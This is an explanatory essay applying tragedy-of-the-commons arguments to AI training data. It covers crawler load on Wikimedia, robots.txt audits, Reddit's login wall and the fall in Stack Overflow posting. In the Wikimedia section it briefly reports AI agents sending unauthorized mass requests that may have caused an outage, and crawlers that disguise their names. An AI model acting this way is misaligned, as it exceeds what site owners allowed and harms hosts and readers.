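# The AI data commons and tragedy-of-the-commons arguments about training data

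## What is the AI data commons, and can training use it up?

The AI data commons is the publicly accessible web content that developers use to train AI models, such as encyclopedia articles, forum posts, news stories, photographs, and computer code. It is called a commons because the public can access it, although much of it is copyrighted. Several writers have argued that AI training damages this resource. Many of them borrow the older idea of the tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource because each gains from taking more while all share the harm. Whether this idea applies to training data depends on what runs out.

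To collect training data, AI companies run crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy them. They also use copies from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes regular snapshots of much of the web. Engineers then filter the copies, removing duplicates and junk and keeping what they judge worth learning from. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) mentions the example of WebText, the dataset behind OpenAI's GPT models, whose makers used the scores Reddit users gave one another's posts to decide what to include. The developer trains a model on the filtered copies, and the original pages stay where they were.

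An owner who objects has two ordinary tools, robots.txt and the site's terms of service. A robots.txt file tells crawlers which parts of a website they may visit, but following it is voluntary. The terms of service set legal conditions for using the site, which the owner can enforce only by taking action against violators. Neither tool is precise. A robots.txt entry applies either to all crawlers or to those it names, so an owner who wants to block only some must identify crawlers by name. But *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) points out that some crawlers give false names and some use one name for several purposes.

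### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay about overpopulation, the biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture. His argument has five premises.

1. Anyone may graze cattle on the pasture, and no rule limits how many.
2. The pasture can feed only so many animals, and the herd has reached that number. (Hardin thought that war, poaching and disease had kept herds below it for centuries.)
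3. The owner of an extra animal keeps the whole gain from it.
4. All the herders share the damage it does to the grass.
5. Each herder does whatever pays him best.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra animal earns its owner 10 but reduces the value of the grass by 20, a loss of 2 for each herder. The owner gains 8 overall, so he adds it. He gains 8 whatever the others do, because he loses 2 for each of their animals whether or not he adds his own. All ten reason the same way and add one animal each. Each herder then earns 10 and loses 20, which leaves him 10 worse off than if nobody had added an animal.

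A tragedy of the commons arises only when the owner's gain from adding an animal is larger than his share of the damage but smaller than the total damage. Here he gains 10, his share of the damage is 2, and the total is 20. If the animal did only 5 of damage in total, or none, the herders as a group would be better off adding it.

Hardin saw two ways to prevent the tragedy, private ownership and government control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career documenting a third, in which users make and enforce their own rules, and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarizes her cases, which include irrigation districts, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests, many of them governed this way for centuries.

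In *An Overview of the Knowledge Commons* (2007), Ostrom and her colleague Charlotte Hess later listed Hardin's mistakes. He described land open to everyone, but a real commons usually has members and rules. He assumed that the herders hardly talk to each other and that each considers only his immediate gain. He also overlooked every remedy except his two. Hess and Ostrom allow that his model fits some situations. Groups manage a shared resource well under suitable conditions, such as clear boundaries and a good way of settling disputes. Ostrom drew her principles from cases of small groups whose members had a lot in common, and she and Hess left open whether those principles apply to something as large as shared knowledge.

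The companies that crawl the web don't look much like the groups Ostrom studied. Some of them hide who they are, and the owner of a small site has probably never spoken to any of them. For companies collecting data, then, the web is fairly close to Hardin's open field. But among the people who contribute that data, Wikipedia's volunteers have rules, monitors and penalties of just the sort Ostrom studied.

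### Does copying a text use it up?

Economists sort goods by two questions. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable when people can be kept from using it. Hess and Ostrom, who write "subtractable" for rival, cross the two and get four types, with these examples:

| | Hard to exclude people | Easy to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| **Not rival** | Public goods: useful knowledge, sunsets | Club goods: journal subscriptions, day-care centers |
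| **Rival** | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, libraries | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers |

The grass in Hardin's pasture is a common-pool resource. An article on an open web page is a public good, and it becomes a club good if its publisher puts it behind a password. In both cases the article is non-rival, because reading or copying it doesn't leave less of it for anyone else.

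Huang and Siddarth, whose paper did much to bring the commons vocabulary into the debate on generative AI, are inconsistent about whether the digital commons is rival. They class it as a common-pool resource, which is rival and non-excludable and so open to Hardin's kind of ruin, but shortly afterwards they write of "non-rivalrous digital goods". Their definition offers a way to reconcile the two, because it covers both the information that people share online and the infrastructure underneath it, from cables to software libraries to standards bodies. Infrastructure can be rival even if information isn't. Neither of the harms they go on to describe, bad machine-made content and a weaker motive to contribute, involves copying that wears out the original.

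The objection to the whole analogy is that overuse can ruin a resource only if use takes something away, and copying takes nothing away. No amount of training reduces the amount of text, so the 20 in the pasture example becomes zero. A company that trains on every Wikipedia article leaves every article there for the next reader and for its own competitors. Pollock made this point against Hess and Ostrom in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, though he wasn't discussing AI. He compared knowledge to a magical food in a fairy tale that grows as people eat it.

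The objection is correct for text that people have already written, but it doesn't address the production of new text, and production was Pollock's own worry. If ten people guard a city at night, one can safely nap, but if each relies on the other nine, nobody keeps watch. Producing knowledge has the same problem, because individuals make the effort and everyone shares the result. In the law article *Give Us Back Our Tragedy*, Bracha reaches a similar conclusion from property law. The usual argument for owning land is that owners prevent overuse. That argument doesn't apply to information, so intellectual property can do good only by giving people a reason to produce more of it.

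Hess and Ostrom agree that ideas are non-rival. They also say that open access to information differs from open access to land, and that more people sharing useful knowledge is generally a gain. But a knowledge commons includes more than ideas. It is information that a community shares, together with the people, rules and infrastructure that maintain it. Hess and Ostrom divide it into three layers: ideas, the artifacts that express them (an article, a database, a web page) and the facilities that store and distribute the artifacts. Digital artifacts are mostly non-rival too, but the facilities, which consist of host computers, routers and bandwidth, have limits. This is why they list a library as a common-pool resource, even though nobody uses up the contents of its books.

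The answer also has to account for labor, a point Garrido-Merchán, who applies Hess and Ostrom's work to AI, makes more plainly than they do. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but somebody has to curate it, document it, host it and defend its license, and hours spent on one of these jobs can't be spent on the others.

Hess and Ostrom add that a new technology, such as the chainsaw or the giant trawler, can bring congestion to a resource that never had any. AI crawlers may be another example. Whether they cause congestion is an empirical question rather than one of definition, because their effect on a server can be measured.

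### Crawler load on Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation is the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and sister projects such as Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million freely licensed images, videos and other files. Three of its staff, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bandwidth used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. The growth came largely from programs collecting images for AI models, with little from human readers.

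Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centers around the world, close to readers. Serving a popular page from one of these copies costs little, but a request for a page that nobody has opened in a while has to go to a core data center, which costs more. Bots make more of these expensive requests because crawlers work through everything, including the pages nobody reads, while people tend to read the same things at the same time. If the two percentages count comparable requests, a bot's page view is roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

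Readers felt the effect when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. His English Wikipedia article had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many visitors also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Human visitors caused the surge, but Mueller and colleagues complain that bots had already used the spare capacity that would have absorbed it. This is rivalry in the strict sense, because a crawler's download left less capacity for readers. The shortage lasted about an hour, until engineers rerouted traffic.

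These numbers are shares and growth rates, not sums of money, and they cover all bots, not just those that collect training data. The Foundation did not say who was running the bots, as heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* observed. The bandwidth figure describes a steady rise, which Mueller and colleagues saw no sign of slowing. The two shares show no such rise. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, the slides it later presented to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, repeated the same 65% and 35%.

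The newest evidence from Wikimedia concerns a different kind of program, AI agents that carry out tasks on the web by themselves. In October 2026 the Foundation said it had traced unauthorized activity to agents that it linked to OpenAI. They had sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and run hundreds of thousands of queries on the Wikidata Query Service, which searches Wikimedia's database of facts, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The Foundation said the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reported. If agents were responsible, even a perfect system for refusing AI training would not have prevented the outage, because these programs were looking things up and doing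 tasks. AI now adds to the load on Wikimedia's servers when people use models as well as when companies build them.

Other hosts have the same problem as Wikimedia. The news site LWN.net said in January 2025 that AI scrapers were slowing its pages for everyone, and likened the traffic to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a site on purpose. Even Tori Noble, who opposes new limits on crawling, accepted in a June 2026 Techdirt defense of automated access that AI bots can strain a site and sometimes take it offline.

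The programmer Simon Willison saw no excuse for any of the load, because Wikipedia offers its content for bulk download and nobody needs to crawl it page by page (Willison, 2025). That is true of the text but, at least at the time, it wasn't true of the images, which were the source of the 50% growth. Under the Foundation's post, a volunteer with the username HaeB, who works on Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*, pointed out that no public bulk copy of the Commons media files had existed for over a decade. Even a company willing to use a bulk download therefore couldn't get the images that way. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material the Foundation does offer in bulk, along with its bug tracker and its code-review site. She said operators want one tool that works on any website and won't build a special one for Wikimedia. Some of the load thus came from the lack of a bulk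 image download, and some came from crawler operators who had no reason to care about the load they caused.

A company whose crawler slows Wikipedia has little reason to care, because it bears almost none of the cost. Hardin's herders, by contrast, go hungry themselves when they overgraze. The Wikimedia Foundation pays for the bandwidth and engineers with donors' money, and readers wait longer for pages. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) conclude in *Mining the commons* that those donors are unwittingly subsidizing proprietary AI. Economists call a cost that one party imposes on another an externality. A single party can cause one, as in the textbook case of a factory that dirties its neighbor's laundry.

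Unlike a herder on an open pasture, a host can also block a crawler, slow it down or charge it. The Foundation does all three. Its engineers block the worst traffic, under a 2025 policy it asks bots that download media files to use no more than two connections at a time and 25 megabits per second, and it has paid-access agreements with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Server capacity is therefore rival but at least partly excludable, so it is closer to a private good that the owner gives away than to an open pasture.

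Hosts cannot always exclude crawlers, however. The Foundation's engineers worked out how much of their expensive traffic was automated only when they noticed, during a migration, that most of it didn't run JavaScript the way a browser does. While a host cannot tell crawlers from readers, it cannot block one without blocking the other, and its capacity is a common-pool resource. HaeB also complained that tighter limits threaten the "right to fork", the freedom of anyone to copy the whole of Wikipedia and start again elsewhere if its managers go wrong.

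The overuse argument is therefore much narrower than its name suggests. Crawlers impose real, avoidable costs on particular hosts and crowd out readers at peak moments, but they do not use up what the hosts publish. Some of the anger is about fairness instead. Noroozian and colleagues compare AI developers to Hardin's herders because the developers seldom return anything to the communities whose work they take. Khattar and Kostakis write of "mining", although Wikipedia, unlike a mine, keeps its contents. The complaint that volunteers work while companies profit would be just as strong if bandwidth were free, and showing that the commons is or isn't being depleted would not settle it.

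### Three arguments that do not need depletion

Heavy crawling does recreate Hardin's trap in one place, among the crawler operators. The shared resource they can use up is site owners' willingness to leave their sites open. Each operator gains by taking as much as it can, but if owners respond by blocking crawlers in general, every operator loses access, including the considerate ones.

The withdrawal argument is that the stock of open content shrinks when owners close their sites, even though nobody has used any of it up. An owner who closes a site saves server costs and may gain something to sell. Everyone who relied on the open copy loses access. Noroozian and colleagues stress that this includes researchers and web archives, because a crude block shuts them out along with the AI companies.

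The idea is older than generative AI. In *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (Bambauer, 2011), the legal scholar Jane Yakowitz, who now publishes as Jane Bambauer, reversed Hardin's argument, so that the harm comes from people taking their data out. She wrote about research data with the names removed. She argued that such data is vital to research and policy, and safe if the names are removed properly, yet privacy scholars were campaigning for laws to restrict it. The numbers from the pasture example also work here. If each of ten people can save 10 by removing a record worth 20 to the group, all ten remove theirs and each ends up 10 worse off.

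Her argument applies to AI training only if the people who supply the pooled data also benefit from it. That is plausible for public-health research. But a newspaper that closes its archive to a company selling a rival source of news may be giving up very little, in which case its decision is sensible and not a tragedy of the commons. How many websites have closed their content to AI training, and who has lost out as a result, are empirical questions.

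Pollock's example of the sleeping guards illustrates under-contribution. Someone who asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it on a public forum saves time, and the company that runs the chatbot gains a customer. But later readers lose an answer they would have found on the forum, and developers eventually lose text they would have trained on. In *Governing the large language model commons*, Makridis and Ammons (2025) apply the phrase "tragedy of the commons" to this problem rather than to overuse. They argue that many organizations draw on the same content, while the incentive to create and check good content weakens because nobody pays for it. The theory is sound but limited. It predicts that contributions will fall, but not by how much, or whether people who never wrote for money will stop because there is none.

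Pollution can damage the commons even if no one leaves or stops contributing. A publisher that fills a site with machine-written text saves money on writers. Readers then have more to sort through, and volunteer moderators have more to check. Noroozian and colleagues expect this to be hardest on small communities, such as those that edit Wikipedia in minority languages. Good pages become harder to find, even if they all stay online unchanged. The text can also make developers' models worse if it ends up in their next dataset.

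## Are websites closing their content to AI training, and what does that change?

Many websites now disallow AI crawlers, and popular sites and reputable news outlets do so most often. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of this. It was produced by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that studies where training data comes from, and it audited about 14,000 web domains behind three public datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. All three are filtered versions of Common Crawl, and many developers train on them or on datasets derived from them.

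### The 2024 audit

The researchers ranked the domains in each dataset by how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they supplied. They took the top 2,000 from each dataset, which came to about 3,950 domains after removing overlaps. For comparison, they drew 10,000 domains at random from the 10 million that appear in all three datasets. They got monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service, from January 2016 to April 2024, from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages.

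The audit tracked the crawlers of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. If a domain's robots.txt bars at least one of these seven organizations from the whole site, all of the domain's tokens count as restricted. Suppose a dataset has 100 tokens, 30 from a newspaper and one each from 70 blogs. If the newspaper bars only OpenAI and the blogs bar none of the seven, 30% of the tokens count as restricted, even though only one of the 71 sites bars anyone and the other six organizations can still crawl everything.

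By this measure, restrictions rose steeply in about a year:

| Tokens restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole datasets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest domains | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest domains | 3% | nearly 45% |

The rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced GPTBot and Google-Extended, crawler names that site owners could block. Some owners may have objected to AI training earlier but had no name to list in robots.txt.

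Terms of service restricted far more, about 45% of the tokens in C4, though that figure is less certain, with a margin of roughly 15 percentage points either way. Many sites had banned automated copying for years, so the restrictions were not a sudden change. Terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. Over the last year of the audit, the share of tokens under restrictive terms grew by a quarter to a half, while the share restricted by robots.txt grew at least sixfold.

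Website owners restricted some AI companies much more than others. Among the largest C4 domains, those barring OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI products and 4.1% for Meta. The headline numbers therefore mostly reflect restrictions on OpenAI. A company that ran its own crawler and obeyed only the entries naming it could have lost access to much less. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many owners didn't know all the crawlers' names. Some 4.5% of websites barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic says are not its crawlers, but didn't bar Anthropic's actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

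Sites' robots.txt files and terms of service also contradicted each other. Some sites prohibited crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file, and others had a restrictive file but no terms. The paper puts these mismatches at 35.1% and 20.3%, but the base for those percentages is unclear, because it also reports that almost all of the largest C4 domains had both documents by 2024. The mismatches matter because most crawlers can't read terms of service, and a robots.txt file has little legal force without them.

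### What the percentages leave out

The 5–7% figure is a share of text. Among websites, 26.5% of the top 2,000 domains had a restrictive robots.txt, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. The typical website therefore had no such restrictions, though a few large sources did.

The percentages also don't show what authors want. Site operators control robots.txt, but on a forum or social network, users write the content. The problem is worse for images. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion links to captioned images. In the part they examined, 60% of the images from the 50 biggest sources came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. But the links lead to the stored image file, often on a delivery service such as Pinterest's image servers, rather than to the page where someone published it. Someone who downloads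 a picture may therefore never see a refusal the photographer posted on her own page.

New restrictions also don't affect existing copies. C4 comes from a crawl made in April 2019, and anyone who downloaded it still has it. The restrictions sites added in 2023 and 2024 limit collecting that text again and collecting what those sites publish next. This favors established developers, who may have old copies of text that a newcomer can't collect without breaking the law or ignoring a site's restrictions.

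### Did the closures continue?

Longpre and colleagues used a standard statistical forecasting model to extend their trends by a year. They predicted that by April 2025, robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4 percentage points of the whole datasets and another 7 to 11 points of the largest domains. Terms of service would restrict another 6 to 10 points of the whole datasets.

The first forecast, which implied a total of 7–11%, looks about right. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took FineWeb-Edu, a newer dataset of educational pages from Common Crawl, and lost 8% of the tokens when they removed every page that was off limits to AI crawlers in January 2025. They used a different dataset and a different list of crawlers, so the comparison is encouraging but not exact. Their result doesn't test the other two forecasts. Testing those would require a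 recount of the same large domains and their terms.

Other researchers have counted websites instead of tokens. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) tracked news sites through archived robots.txt files. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million sites that Chrome users visit most. The newest count, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)*, covers 6,368 of the 10,000 most popular domains, leaving out those whose robots.txt it could not retrieve.

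| Count | Date | Sites | Share that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | September 2023 | Reputable news sites | 23% (at least one AI crawler) |
| Same | May 2025 | Reputable news sites | nearly 60% (at least one AI crawler) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | Top million | 10.6% (GPTBot) |
| Same | August–September 2025 | Top thousand | 25.2% (GPTBot) |
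| AnswerIndex | November 2026 | Top 10,000, where readable | 16.8% (GPTBot) |

Blocking clearly spread between 2023 and 2025, but robots.txt files show no obvious surge since then. The 16.8% rate for the top 10,000 sites falls between the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a year earlier, 25.2% for the top thousand and 13.4% for the top 100,000. The two counts use different popularity lists, so a modest rise or fall could go undetected.

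Small differences in counting method can affect the measured blocking rate more than a year of actual change. AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot, then lowered the figure to 16.8%. It had counted 715 sites that denied access to their robots.txt as blocking all crawlers, but the official standard lets crawlers treat such sites as unrestricted.

Robots.txt only asks crawlers to stay away, so counts of it also miss owners who block them outright. Cloudflare, which handles more than 16% of global internet traffic on behalf of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). The paper quotes Cloudflare figures showing that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Blocking appeals to owners who tolerated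 crawling because it brought readers, since the AI companies send them almost none. By June 2026, Reuters and Time were also blocking all AI bots except those they had approved, as Southern (2026) reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*.

A block on AI crawlers may reflect a software default rather than a decision by the site's owner. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that publishing software and search-optimization tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. Some publishers also sell access to one AI company while blocking others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other papers admitted OpenAI, with which they had licensing agreements, but barred its competitors.

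### Reddit and the login wall

A login requirement withdraws a page from the commons much more fully than a robots.txt entry, which leaves the page open to human readers. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that more sites would move behind logins and paywalls if owners got no better way to control the use of their data.

On October 29, 2026, Reddit said it would become a primarily logged-in site. Its users wrote nearly all of its more than 27 billion posts and comments. Fischer (2026) reported in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that tests would begin outside the United States before the end of the year. The homepage will stay open, as will pages reached from a search engine or a shared link. Reddit had not yet decided what else people without accounts could see.

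Reddit's move to require logins could affect most of its audience. Nearly 59% of its daily users were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026). Many of them only read. Sarah Gilbert, a Cornell researcher, told Marketplace that she expects the change to leave such readers out of the communities at the heart of the site (*Reddit pivots to a login-only experience*, 2026).

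AI scraping was one of several motives. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told Fischer that logged-in users stay longer and that the company can target ads to them better. Traffic from search engines was also falling. But Huffman said he had resisted the change because he believed in the open internet, and that unauthorized scraping helped change his mind. Reddit says most of that scraping targets pages anyone can see without an account.

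Reddit will continue to license its content to AI companies, including Google, whose deal is reportedly worth $60 million a year. Model developers who pay will therefore keep their access, while readers without an account may lose some of theirs.

### Has it held back AI models?

Longpre and colleagues predicted that the restrictions, if respected or enforced, would "severely hamper" efforts to improve models by training them on ever more data. Fan and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far. They trained one model on all of FineWeb-Edu and another on the same dataset without the opted-out pages, and called the difference in performance the data compliance gap. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

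On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the compliant model 42.8. That difference isn't meaningful, since the two models' scores on one test differed by more than five points. The researchers then simulated the whole news industry opting out by also removing 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6.

The compliant model did do worse in narrower areas, including facts that come from tables, lists and databases, and false claims written to fool a language model. To test particular fields, the team took a compliant model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the opted-out medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9.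 The biomedical score did not improve in a shorter version of the experiment, so the medical gap is real but small. Opted-out news and science sites made no consistent difference.

The gap is small partly because sites republish text from other sites. For example, documents with a long passage matching the New York Times website made up 0.354% of the full dataset and 0.267% of the compliant one. This helps developers who want to respect opt-outs, but it also means that a publisher that closes its own site removes only some of its work from the pool.

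The experiment is weaker evidence about data scaling than it may seem. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so it tested whether the opted-out pages were better than their replacements, not whether developers will run short of text. Common Crawl also obeys robots.txt, so even the "full" dataset lacked anything a site had published after barring Common Crawl, and the comparison provides little evidence about the loss of new material. Fan and colleagues applied only robots.txt, which removed 8% of the text, whereas obeying terms of service too would remove something like half. They also note that they lacked the resources to check whether the gap grows with larger models.

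Leading AI models have kept improving since 2024, which suggests that restrictions on web data have not severely slowed progress.

But that improvement can't show how much the restrictions have hurt models. Models also get better when a company uses more computing power or better training methods, and those gains could hide the harm from missing data. Nobody outside a leading company can compare its models with versions trained on an unrestricted web. Such a company can also license content and reuse old copies, and whether AI companies obey robots.txt at all is disputed. The prediction of severe harm has so far been wrong about leading developers, but nobody has tested at scale what would happen if everyone honored every restriction.

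### What blocking costs publishers

Owners who close their sites to AI crawlers may also lose visits. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which blocked AI crawlers at different times from mid-2023. They compared the change in visits at papers that had just blocked crawlers with the change over the same weeks at papers that had not. For example, if visits fell 10% at the first group and 3% at the second, the estimated effect of blocking would be a fall of 7 percentage points.

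The researchers estimated that traffic fell by about 7% within six weeks of the block. Traffic at the two groups had moved together beforehand, and the effect disappeared when they assigned fake blocking dates at random. Data from a panel of human web users showed a similar drop, which suggests that the missing visitors were not just bots, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no drop at all. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and publishers outside the top 50 showed no clear loss.

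Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocking newspapers less, so fewer readers thought of visiting them. This is hard to believe for 2023 and early 2024 because the effect is so large, and fewer than 1% of the ChatGPT conversations from those years that Longpre and colleagues examined concerned news. Something else may have changed at the newspapers that blocked, and the comparison can't rule this out because only six newspapers in the main sample never blocked. Still, some publishers removed their blocks in 2024, perhaps because they concluded that staying closed wasn't worth it.

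### Which news stays open

Reliable news sites block AI crawlers much more often than unreliable ones do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that grades news outlets for accuracy and political slant. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites tend to be more popular, but that does not explain the entire gap. Using the same organization's ratings, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58% of politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

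A crawler that obeys these files will collect a worse selection of news. How much this worsens the training data is less clear. In FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between 2020 and 2025, a large relative drop in a tiny part of the data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that strongly partisan sites made up a growing share, but they give inconsistent figures for the increase and do not claim that blocking caused it. Meanwhile, the share of FineWeb text that an automated grader rated educational rose slightly.

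General-knowledge tests would probably miss a political tilt, so the near-zero compliance gap doesn't rule one out. A developer can correct for the imbalance by giving reliable sources more weight, if enough of them remain.

### Archives and researchers

The blocks also affect organizations that don't sell AI models. Among sites in the audit that blocked any of the tracked crawlers, 83.4% blocked Common Crawl and 32.3% blocked the Internet Archive. Some owners blocked these archives deliberately, because AI companies download the archives' copies. Others were tired of listing crawlers by name and blocked them all. By November 2026, slightly more top sites blocked Common Crawl (17.8%) than GPTBot (16.8%), according to AnswerIndex.

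Researchers have a harder time working around this loss than AI companies do. OpenAI can sign a contract with a newspaper that has blocked it, but a graduate student studying how the news has changed usually can't. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many on subjects unrelated to AI. The withdrawal argument is strongest for these researchers, because they did not cause the dispute and have nothing to offer the owners to end it.

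Research on the closures depends on the same archives. Longpre and colleagues could reconstruct eight years of robots.txt files only because the Wayback Machine had saved them. Fan and colleagues drew a timeline of blocking by the 20 sites that lost the most pages from their dataset, but they had to leave out The Guardian because they could not get its old robots.txt files from the Internet Archive.

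## Are people contributing less, and is machine-written text degrading the web?

Programmers have almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow, for years the main public site for programming help, and chatbots are a large part of the reason. The evidence of a similar loss at Reddit and Wikipedia is much weaker. Machine-written text now makes up a large share of new web pages. The best-known warning about this text is that models trained on it will decay. That warning assumes that new text replaces old text, but most of the old text on the web is still available.

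### The paradox of reuse

A site can lose visitors because other services reuse its content. Google, for example, shows facts from Wikipedia in boxes on its results page, so people who want only the fact don't need to open the article. Huang and Siddarth call this the "paradox of reuse", a term they take from a 2017 paper by McMahon and colleagues. Chatbots extend the effect from single facts to whole explanations.

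Some visitors to a site end up adding to it, by fixing a mistake or asking a question that somebody answers in public, so fewer visitors may mean fewer contributors. But a site can lose many readers without losing many contributors. Most visitors to Wikipedia want a quick fact, while editors often write because they enjoy it or want to give something back.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The main study of this effect, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four similar sites. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site. Users of both could not easily access ChatGPT.

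Posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to comparison sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By the end of April 2023, the gap had reached about 25%. The researchers consider that a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. Questions alone fell by about 10%, but that estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

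The decline since then has been much larger. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these yearly totals from the site's public database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

Stack Overflow users asked 969 questions in September 2026, down from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Figures for single months are unreliable. For June 2026, KIberblick reports 1,705 questions and PPC Land reports 1,076, although both used the same database. Both figures are more than 99% below the 2014 peak.

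Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT. Users had long complained that moderators closed questions too quickly and treated beginners harshly. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which ran into problems such as being closed, getting no response or receiving an unexplained negative score. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* notes that from about 2020, programmers also moved to Discord and Telegram groups, where asking was easier. But these causes explain a slow decline better than a sudden one. Questions fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, then by 70% between 2022 and 2024. The causes probably reinforced each other, since people put off by harsh moderation could now ask a chatbot instead.

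Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object to the comparison with other websites because it counts anything else that happened only at Stack Overflow in those months as an effect of ChatGPT. They instead compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law, money and computer trouble, with 90 devoted to hobbies such as knitting. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release to the same months afterwards, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to those in the hobby communities. The margin of error excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

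They then repeated the calculation for 66 pretend release dates from before ChatGPT existed, and found effects as large as those other researchers had published. Six communities for idle curiosity, for example, seemed to lose 18% of their posts to ChatGPT, but they had already been shrinking at about that rate.

This is a good reason to distrust small estimates, including the 15% for Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But a drift of 18% a year can't explain the later decline. It would have cut Stack Overflow's monthly questions by about half between November 2022 and September 2026, and they fell by 99%. The main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when people had only begun to use chatbots, so it is weak evidence about Reddit today.

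### Were the lost questions routine?

The commons may have lost little if the only questions people stopped posting were those a chatbot answers well. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* by having an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions, mostly about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly in popular subjects, where models had plenty of text to learn from.

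However, the total number of questions shrank. If the same shares held for the whole site, programmers asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, based on KIberblick's counts. That would be a drop of roughly 86%, even though the share of advanced questions more than tripled.

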